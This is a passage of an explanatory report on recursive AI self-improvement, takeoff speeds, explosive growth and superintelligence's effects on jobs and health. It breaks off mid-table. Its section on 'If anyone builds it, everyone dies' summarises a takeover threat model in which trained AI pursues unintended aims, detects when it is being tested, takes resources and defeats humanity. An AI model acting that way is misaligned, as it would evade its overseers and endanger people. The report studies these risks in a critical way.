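It follows that there will be AI++, Chalmers's term for superintelligence. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He adds the condition "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, and deliberate prevention. He measures intelligence here only by behaviour, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the machines are conscious.

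Chalmers gives two main reasons to accept the first premise. He argues that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He finds little evidence for the objection that some of what the brain does is not mechanical, but accepts that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. He admits that every route to AI had proved surprisingly difficult by 2010.

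The second premise depends on how people make the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but he notes that improving the process doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more accurate copy of a brain isn't more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks much more extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. To reject this premise, a critic could argue that nothing can be much more intelligent than a human, or that people can build minds as good as their own but no better, though either would be a remarkable coincidence.

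The third premise is the most disputed. It relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

### If intelligence is not one quantity

The argument so far depends on intelligence being something a machine can have more or less of. Many researchers accept a measure of general intelligence in people, but others deny that there is any single thing to measure. Even if there is such a thing in people, abilities that occur together in humans might not occur together in machines.

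Chalmers therefore restates the argument without mentioning intelligence. Let G be an ability that improves a system's capacity to create systems with still more of G. Programming is a plausible candidate. Let H be an ability that people care about, such as medical research. If G keeps increasing in this way, and large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H, both will explode.

The link between G and H could easily fail. A program might become vastly better at writing programs without getting much better at finding treatments for dementia. Chalmers replies that a great designer doesn't need an ability itself if it can build another system that has it. But the designer would still have to find out whether that system worked, and testing a drug usually takes much longer than testing a computer program.

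In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, and "broad" ones, which raise economic output. A feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, mainly in areas such as software, games and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answers. The parent in our family could therefore see AI rapidly become far better at programming while medicine changes little.

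### Diminishing returns

Prinz (2012), in a reply to Chalmers, restates the third premise as a simple induction: we can expect to reach the next level of artificial intelligence from any level, so the levels keep rising. But an endless series of improvements can add up to very little. Chalmers considers the possibility that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence is followed by a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even after infinitely many generations, the total gain would be only about 21 per cent. If every generation instead gained 10 per cent, intelligence would be more than 100 times its starting level after 49 generations.

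Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but still finds the proportionality thesis plausible. He points out that Alan Turing was only modestly more able than an average person, yet his work led to the computer, while the average person's led to nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing picked a problem nobody had solved yet, and an equally gifted person today would face harder ones.

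A physicist commenting on *Superintelligence 5* described how quickly experiments in a field can become more complicated. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, led to a Nobel prize and involved putting it on a surface, attaching a few wires and taking measurements at low temperature. Within years, the clearest way to publish a paper in the physicist's area was to stack graphene, boron nitride and more graphene without letting the two graphene layers touch, position many wires precisely, and then destroy the surface underneath.

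The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found a similar pattern across a range of industries, products and firms, where research effort rose while research productivity fell. However, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can still accelerate when each improvement takes more work, provided that enough extra people work in parallel and build on one another's results. AI systems that can do research could supply many more workers. The outcome then depends on whether their number grows faster than the problems get harder.

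### When automated research speeds itself up

Suppose that AI does all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling the efficiency of the software means that it needs half as much computing to reach the same level of ability. Because the researchers are themselves programs, they can then do twice as much research on the same chips.

Let E be the total research effort so far and A the efficiency of the software. If every doubling of E brings r doublings of A, then in suitable units

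A = E^r

Each doubling of E takes twice as much new work as the one before, but the researchers work 2^r times as fast, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long. Successive doublings get shorter if r is above 1, get longer if r is below 1, and take the same time if r is exactly 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain in each round | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
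| Length of first round | 12 months | 12 months |
| Length of second round | 14.8 months | 9.7 months |
| Length of third round | 18.2 months | 7.9 months |
| Total efficiency gain | 4.3 times in 45 months | 14.9 times in 30 months |

At r = 0.7 progress never stops, but the tenth round takes six and a half years. At r = 1.3 the rounds shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about five years and four months. As with Sandberg's equation, something would break the pattern before then.

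Cunningham and colleagues call this quantity the return to research, or r, and estimate it by comparing growth rates. They use a 2024 estimate that software efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers and computing power at AI companies have also roughly tripled each year, so they put r at about 1, right at the threshold. Under other estimates in their paper, r is about 0.8 if efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and about 2.1 if it grows tenfold. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether r is above or below 1.

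### Experiments, chips and data

Even with r above 1, automated research could slow down if it ran short of something that software can't supply, such as computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about 10 per cent of its research computing to train the final versions of its models and 90 per cent on experiments. A million new AI researchers might have plenty of ideas but spend most of their time waiting for chips to test them on.

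Automated research may also improve only some of the steps in building an AI system. Suppose that two steps each account for half the cost, and that AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only 49.5%, and even making that step free would cut the total by only 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause growth spurts that fade once the step that hasn't improved makes up most of the cost.

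Better algorithms may not be enough without larger training runs, because some of the improvements found so far help mainly at large scale. High-quality data could also run short. Revenue from more capable AI might ease both limits by paying for more chips and data, but building data centres and power stations takes longer than changing a program.

People could also stop the process. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines themselves, won't want to build the next generation. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not prevent such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first. Local opposition, however, led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

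### How much AI research AI already does

The most striking figures come from AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, describes in *When AI builds itself* how its staff went from writing code by hand to using chatbots for short pieces, and then to using agents that write entire files. The table combines self-reported figures from *RSI Is the New AGI*, Cunningham and colleagues, and an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI.

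| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its code written by Claude | From under 5% before the first release of its coding agent to 80% in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Researchers' estimates of how much Claude multiplies their productivity | About 4 times, in spring 2026 |
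| Anthropic | How often Claude beat human researchers at choosing what to do next | 50% for models from 2025, 64% for one tested in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing spent on running AI to write code | Up 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Daily spending on coding agents for the median researcher | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August |

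Some of these figures are weak evidence of the quality of the research. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, and OpenAI's figures measure only what the company spends on AI. Still, a company probably wouldn't spend $600 a day per researcher on something it found useless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can do a growing share of research without creating a sustained loop in which each improvement makes further improvements easier.

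Evidence from outside the companies is less dramatic. In early 2026, METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, surveyed technical workers, who thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. That survey also relied on people's own estimates. An earlier experiment found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced software developers less productive.

METR has also compared AI with people on a real research problem. Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project, had found 82 ways to train a small language model faster, which together made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further gain of 1 per cent took a person about 16 hours and cost about $2,500, The Decoder reports. It then let six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000. At METR's rough rate, $10,000 of human work would produce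 a gain of about 4 per cent, but the AI models made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easier improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an AI to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, and report a common view that AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, show fast but uneven progress. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of their release, though some scores are inflated because test questions had leaked into the training data. According to the companies' own reports on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AI models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but solved few of the complex debugging problems.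 Another 2026 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found weaknesses in both choosing research ideas and carrying them out. OpenAI has since released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, so some of these results may be out of date.

Cunningham and colleagues use such evidence to roughly estimate whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. If r is about 1, those points would have to roughly double research effort to keep the acceleration going, which is about 15 per cent more effort per point.

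Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI made them four times as productive over that period. If so, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so the true return was probably even further below the threshold.

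That 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and they think the return has been rising, so the return on the most recent models could be closer to 15 per cent, or above it. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the new model made its research 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues would like randomised trials to measure how much researchers gain from more capable models. Existing studies of AI and productivity don't report their results in a way that settles this.

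## How fast and how abrupt the change could be

Even if AI research began to speed itself up, the wider change might take two years or fifty. For somebody with a job, a mortgage and a child at school, the pace could matter as much as how capable the machines eventually become.

### Fast, accelerating and abrupt change

Fast change, accelerating change and sudden jumps are easy to confuse. The table shows the yearly output of three imaginary countries.

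| Year | Fast growth | Accelerating growth | Slow growth with one jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 130 | 102 | 102 |
| 2 | 169 | 106 | 152 |
| 3 | 220 | 115 | 154 |
| 4 | 286 | 133 | 156 |

The fast country grows at a constant 30 per cent a year. The accelerating country doubles its growth rate every year, from 2 per cent to 16 per cent, but after four years it still produces less than half as much as the fast country. The country with the jump gains 2 points every year except the year of the jump.

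A change can be smooth and still overwhelm people. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares rapid AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where the height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next, but the slope is so steep that nobody would want to ski down it.

### How often technology has jumped

To find out how common jumps are, researchers at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, looked for them in the history of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump, or discontinuity, by how many years early it arrived:

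size in years = (new record − old record) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the old record

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a good example of abrupt progress. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record for the warmest superconductor had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year. It stood at 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1986, and a new material raised it to 93 kelvin in 1987. The 58-degree gain would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took one, a discontinuity of about 140 years.

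AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. The researchers found at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate in 20 of them, and at least one equal to a hundred or more years in 15. Many of the 88 jumps they counted were in patchy or erratic records, where a surprising new point means little. Only 14 were both larger than a hundred years and a clear break with an established trend, and ten events caused all 14.

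Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained one of these large, clear jumps. This share overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that about four of a separate list of 50 technologies, or 8 per cent, would show such a jump, and suggests that even this may be too high.

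A large jump in one measurement can make little difference to ordinary life. The table combines AI Impacts' figures with details from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) and AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Its holds were never full, and it lost money for years |
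| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | It took 16 hours to send 98 words, and failed after about a month |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the ocean | 351 | It took about 16 hours, in a modified bomber |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | There was no clear gain in explosive power per dollar |

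The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers expect a trend to follow. The figure for the *Great Eastern* assumes linear or exponential growth. But warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that headed towards infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

The transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly far enough to cross the ocean, so their speed didn't count towards the record for crossing it. When they gained the range, years of improvement appeared in the record all at once. Something similar could happen to the 40-year-old employee in our family. An AI that makes too many mistakes to work unsupervised might improve for years without threatening the job, then replace the employee soon after it becomes reliable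 enough.

AI performance has mostly improved smoothly on past measures. Grace found no jump equal to ten years of progress in the ratings of chess programs, and AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend. She also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change of pace. After the breakthrough in superconductors, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Of 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as such a change. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress.

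### A slow takeoff could still be fast

Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studied the question for AI Impacts, reports that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

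The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that uses economic output instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Even in a slow takeoff, output would therefore grow by about 19 per cent a year over those four years, which is roughly six times the recent rate and faster than at any time in economic history.

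Kokotajlo looked for times when growth sped up too abruptly to pass a version of this test, which requires any doubling of world output to follow one that took no more than four times as long. He found two apparent cases. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. Growth probably also failed the test between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, but the records from that time are very thin. Growth during the industrial revolution passed the test.

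*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses simple arithmetic to show that a takeoff could pass Christiano's test and still surprise people. The example assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
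| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and even slight growth in human output would complete the doubling. The one-year doubling comes afterwards, so this counts as a slow takeoff. Yet growth looks normal in the first year, and four years later the economy is almost four times as large.

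Christiano expects a slow takeoff because people can usually build a worse version of a machine before a better one, and a slightly worse AI should have nearly as much effect. Yudkowsky, who expects something more abrupt, replies that a nearly working version may not exist for long. Before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was one that almost could, but only about an hour earlier. A less capable AI could likewise come first without giving anyone time to prepare, though the comparison doesn't show that AI has a similar threshold.

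Tom Davidson, who wrote a report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff by what AI can do. It begins when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends at 100 per cent. Most of the employee's colleagues might still have jobs at the 20 per cent mark. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his estimate for the whole period as about three years, roughly the length of a university degree, with AI well beyond human ability within a year after that.

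### Why growth might speed up again

World output has grown by about 3 per cent a year in recent decades. Some economists and forecasters think advanced AI could raise this to 30 per cent or more, which they call explosive growth. They start from the fact that growth has sped up before.

*Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) estimates world output over two million years and divides this history into eras of hunting, farming and industry, each with its own typical growth rate. According to *Phase Shifts*, output doubled about every 225,000 years in the hunting era, every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with farming, then another 60 times faster with industry.

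Hanson suggested in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that machine intelligence could start another era of growth. If growth sped up by a factor similar to those of earlier transitions, 60 to 250, he expected output to double every week to every month. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Hanson's shorter times make sense if industrial growth first speeds up further, and *Phase Shifts* reports that he expected its doubling time to fall to about six years.

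The change could also arrive quickly. In a passage in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, Hanson calculates that if the next transition resembled the industrial revolution, output would start doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a million-fold within two more years. The article's author found this hard to believe. Two earlier transitions are very little evidence for a third, and Hanson himself wrote in 1998 that the pattern only "weakly suggests" one.

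Other researchers look for a mechanism. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same history might show continuous acceleration instead of separate eras. David Roodman modeled this acceleration in work published by Coefficient Giving, building on earlier research by the economist Michael Kremer. For most of history, more output could feed more people. More people had more ideas, such as better ploughs or crops, which raised output again and made the next round of growth faster.

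The loop weakened around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Output kept growing, but the number of people with ideas no longer grew in proportion. If the older pattern is extended, Roodman's equations give infinite output in about 2047. As with Sandberg's equation, this means only that something must break the pattern before then.

AI could restore the loop because an economy can turn output into machines much faster than into educated adults. More machines would produce more output, which would pay for more machines. In Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson argues that standard growth models usually predict explosive growth once machines can substitute very well for workers.

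A made-up example shows how the economy could grow quickly without any new ideas. Suppose a machine that fully replaces a worker costs as much as it produces in one year, and the machines' owners spend 30 per cent of output on more of them. If none wear out, the number of machines grows by 30 per cent a year, and so does output. If each machine costs twice as much, growth is 15 per cent. Machines that also did research could keep lowering the cost, which would speed up growth.

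*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that such models are fragile because they assume that doubling the machines at least doubles output. If output rises even slightly less than that, returns diminish and explosive growth eventually ends.

Diminishing returns would eventually end explosive growth, but that might take a long time. Suppose that ten times as many machines produce only eight times as much output. If the stock of machines starts out growing by 30 per cent a year, it will still be growing by about 15 per cent a year when there are a thousand times as many. In this example, the burst of growth could last for most of somebody's career.

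Researchers who know these models well still disagree about how likely explosive growth is. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, Tamay Besiroglu gives it a 65 per cent chance, while the economist Matt Clancy gives it 10 to 20 per cent. Clancy points out that even 20 per cent annual growth, the lower end of their definition, would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress into a decade.

### What could hold growth back

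The economist William Baumol observed that four musicians need about as long to play a string quartet today as they did when the composer wrote it. Their pay has risen anyway, because they could take better-paid work elsewhere, so live music has become more expensive compared with factory goods. As machines make more things cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever machines haven't improved, and those activities increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

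The economist Charles Jones compares essential tasks to the links of a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Drug trials would be a weak link, however good AI became at chemistry. If a share s of all work cannot be sped up or replaced, total output can rise to at most 1/s times its original level, even if everyone moves into the slow tasks.

| Share of work that stays slow | Largest possible rise in output |
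|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold |
| 20% | 5-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold |
| 0.14% | About 700-fold |

These limits are severe if a lot of essential work needs a human being. They are stricter than those in real life, because people can often find substitutes. Most people listen to quartets on recordings, for example, and a 75-year-old might accept a robot's help with shopping, though perhaps not its company. If machines could eventually do every task, no bottlenecks of this kind would remain. The table shows that a bottleneck can prevent explosive growth without preventing upheaval, since an economy that produced 20 times as much would be unlike any today.

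Governments may deliberately slow change through planning rules, drug trials or requirements that a licensed person sign off on decisions. A common reply is that countries compete. If a country that produces 1 per cent of world output grew by 30 per cent a year while the others grew by 3 per cent, its output would match theirs combined in about 20 years. Other countries would have a strong reason to copy its rules long before then. However, that country would need foreign chips, materials and customers, so the rest of the world could hold it back.

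In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will probably take decades to unfold. They compare AI with electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products and getting people to adopt them, and they expect adoption to be slowest. Factory owners got little out of electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Hospitals, banks and courts would also have to reorganise to get the most out of AI, and people are rightly cautious where a mistake could kill somebody.

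This argument holds even if AI itself improves very quickly, because an insurance company doesn't rewrite its procedures every time a better model comes out. But a capable AI could plan its own introduction, train the staff and write the software, while electric motors couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. New companies could also build everything around AI from the start and take customers from the old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's account therefore seems most convincing for hospitals and courts, which new companies can't easily replace, and least convincing for work that people already do entirely on computers.

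### What the rates mean for one working life

Small differences in yearly growth compound into very large ones over a career. The table shows the effect over 25 years, slightly less than the employee has left before retirement.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 times as much |
| 5% | 14 years | 3.4 times as much |
| 10% | 7 years | 11 times as much |
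| 19% | 4 years | 77 times as much |
| 30% | 2.6 years | About 700 times as much |

If an employee on $50,000 a year got raises that exactly matched growth in output, after 25 years they would earn about $82,000 a year at 2 per cent growth and $35 million at 30 per cent. Nothing guarantees such raises. If machines did the extra work and the employee's pay stayed the same, 25 years of 30 per cent growth would shrink the share of the economy's output that the pay could buy to about a 700th of what it was.

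The speed of a change can matter even when the result is the same. Suppose AI takes over an equal share of the work in the employee's profession each year, until it does everything the profession now does. The employee has just taken out a $250,000 mortgage at 5 per cent interest, to repay over 25 years.

| | Over 2 years | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the work lost each year | 50% | 10% | 2% |
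| Employee's age at the end | 42 | 50 | 90 |
| Employee's job | Gone before there is time to retrain | Likely to go in mid-career, with time to retrain once | May last until retirement at 67 |
| Mortgage still owed at the end | About $239,000 | About $185,000 | Nothing, after 25 years of payments |
| Child's age at the end | 10 | 18 | 58 |
| Child's schooling | Most of it still ahead, in schools that have had no time to adapt | Finished, after planning for jobs that were disappearing | Finished long ago, with most of a career behind them |

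Retirement explains much of the difference. If people work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, about 2.5 per cent of a profession retires each year. Over 50 years, employers could shrink the profession to nothing by not replacing people who retired. Over ten years, retirement would cover only about a quarter of the losses, and over two years about a twentieth. The remaining workers would have to change jobs or lose them.

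The ten-year change could be harder on the child than the two-year one. With the two-year change, the child would know by age 10 that the profession had gone. A teenager halfway through the ten-year change might see half the old jobs still there and reasonably train for one. A slower change gives people more time, but also more chances to prepare for work that will disappear.

### What current measures show

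Recent measures of AI ability show fast progress that has sped up over the past few years, but no sudden jump. According to Epoch AI's "AI capabilities progress has sped up", the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. The pace has been steady since. Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra shows that the top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

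By AI Impacts' measure, a single new model would have to gain more than 150 points on this index to count as a ten-year discontinuity. The best score has risen by only about 41 points since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a change could feel very sudden to users without counting as a discontinuity on the index. Nobody knows how much useful work a point represents. An ordinary gain of a few points might make AI reliable in some profession, much as a little extra range allowed aeroplanes to cross the Atlantic.

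METR, which tested AI on the NanoGPT speedrun, uses a more intuitive scale called the "time horizon". An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI has a 50 per cent chance of completing. "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

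By May 2026, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The horizon is also based on succeeding half the time, which is not enough for most jobs, such as preparing tax returns.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI can complete multi-week software projects on its own, forecasters who expect slow progress should reconsider. A two-week project takes about 80 working hours, five times METR's 16-hour horizon. The horizon would grow that much in about seven months at the faster doubling rate and about 15 months at the slower one. Neither estimate accounts for the higher reliability an employer would want or the possibility that the trend will change.

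Economic output has not taken off in the same way. At 3 per cent a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double, compared with four years in Christiano's test. This is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but much weaker evidence about the next few years. In the example where AI output triples annually, growth is still only 2 per cent at one point, yet four years later the economy is almost four times as large. Kokotajlo has also argued that people could lose the ability to change AI's course before growth speeds up at all, because a system might gain decisive influence over governments or armies without first producing more goods.

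## What superintelligence would mean for work, health and political voice

Nobody can tell from growth figures whether a family's members would be alive, able to pay their bills or able to influence their government. Well-informed people give opposite answers to all three questions, even when they agree that machines will overtake human ability.

### The argument that everyone would die

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill every human being. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they consider loss of control the default result of building superhuman AI. Their case has five main premises:

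1. Companies can build machines that far surpass people at almost everything.
2. Companies train these machines instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose exactly what a machine ends up wanting.
3. A superintelligence with aims of its own would want resources that people depend on, and would not need people.
4. In a conflict with humanity, it would win.
5. People would have to get its aims right at the first attempt, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

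The second premise is about training, which adjusts billions of numbers until a system's answers score well. Engineers can't read the system's aims from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI trained to please people might likewise pursue something that only resembles pleasing them. Critics reply that developers, unlike evolution, can test and retrain a system thousands of times. But good test results are less reassuring if the system can tell when it is being tested.

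The third premise doesn't require malice, since builders can destroy an anthill without hating ants. One objection is that an AI with even slight concern for people might leave them enough to live on. Under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, humans would need only 0.01 per cent of resources. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would produce even slight concern of the right kind, and nobody can yet measure how likely it is to do so.

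To support the fourth premise, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that chess programs easily beat the best human players. But chess players start with equal forces and see the whole board, while a new AI would have no army and would rely on people for electricity and chips. The comparison becomes more convincing if people later give AI control of factories, laboratories and weapons.

The fifth premise depends partly on how quickly AI improves. If ability rises in small steps, people could learn from systems that can do serious damage but can't take over. Smooth progress on current measures gives this objection some support. But gradual progress would help only if companies and governments acted on the warnings, and the final step to systems that could take over would still be untested. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier complains that the book only partly explains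 some of its premises. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also treats the case as unproven.

The near-certainty in the book's title requires every premise to be nearly certain. If each of the five premises had a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be 59 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be 33 per cent. Yudkowsky has objected to calculations like this because people who split a prediction into steps tend to underestimate the probability of each step. A reader who rejects the near-certainty could still conclude that the risk is far larger than most people would accept from a bridge or a medicine.

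### The prospect of much longer lives

The best-known optimistic account is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It describes what might happen if everything went right, and Amodei discusses the risks separately in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects such a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

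Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major advance a year in tools for measuring or altering living things, and that these advances account for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks many could have come earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years to use it for gene editing. If more talent would have shortened such delays, AI might increase the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

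Amodei also explains why he is very sceptical of a hundredfold increase, which would fit a century of progress into one year. Cells grow at their own speed, and some experiments cannot begin until others have finished. Researchers often lack good data, and the body is so complicated that it is hard to isolate the effect of changing one thing. Clinical trials take years, partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than old ones, so researchers need many patients to detect the difference. He expects trials of very effective drugs to go faster, and notes that regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months.

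Within those limits, Amodei expects treatments for nearly all natural infections, reductions of 95 per cent or more in cancer, and an average lifespan of about 150. The trends he cites only partly support these predictions. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87 per cent in a century and take about 148 years to fall by 95 per cent, so his prediction requires more than a compressed century of progress at the current rate. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died. As Amodei acknowledges, slowing ageing would require different treatments. Testing them could take decades unless researchers found a reliable early sign that a treatment was working.

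The timing matters most to the parent, who is 75 in 2026. If the kind of AI Amodei describes arrived in 2033, when Metaculus forecasts general AI, his period of rapid progress would end between 2038 and 2043, when the parent would be 87 to 92. Amodei expects medicine to prevent Alzheimer's disease but says existing damage may be very difficult to reverse, so a cure could arrive within the parent's lifetime but too late to help them.

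### How automation could raise wages and then cut them

A longer life also costs more, and most people pay for it by working. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as machines learn to do more. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks.

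Automation affects wages in two opposing ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work that only people can do. It also pushes people out of other tasks, so more of them compete for the work that remains. Eventually there are too few human-only tasks to employ everyone, and some people have to do work a machine could do equally well. From then on, an extra worker adds no more to production than an extra machine would.

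The table applies Korinek and Suh's equations and starting values to our 40-year-old employee, who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that nobody builds any more machines.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Total output (start = 100) | Employee's salary | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | $50,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 119 | $41,500 | 46% |
| 75% | 127 | $32,600 | 34% |
| 82% or more | 131 | $17,800 | 18% |

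Wages reach their lowest point while people are still needed for 18 per cent of tasks. Output rises by nearly a third, but the gains go to the owners of machines, whose return roughly triples. That gives them a strong reason to build more machines, which makes human workers scarce again and raises wages. Wages therefore depend on whether people build machines faster than machines take over tasks. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

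| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, roughly in line with output growth of 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
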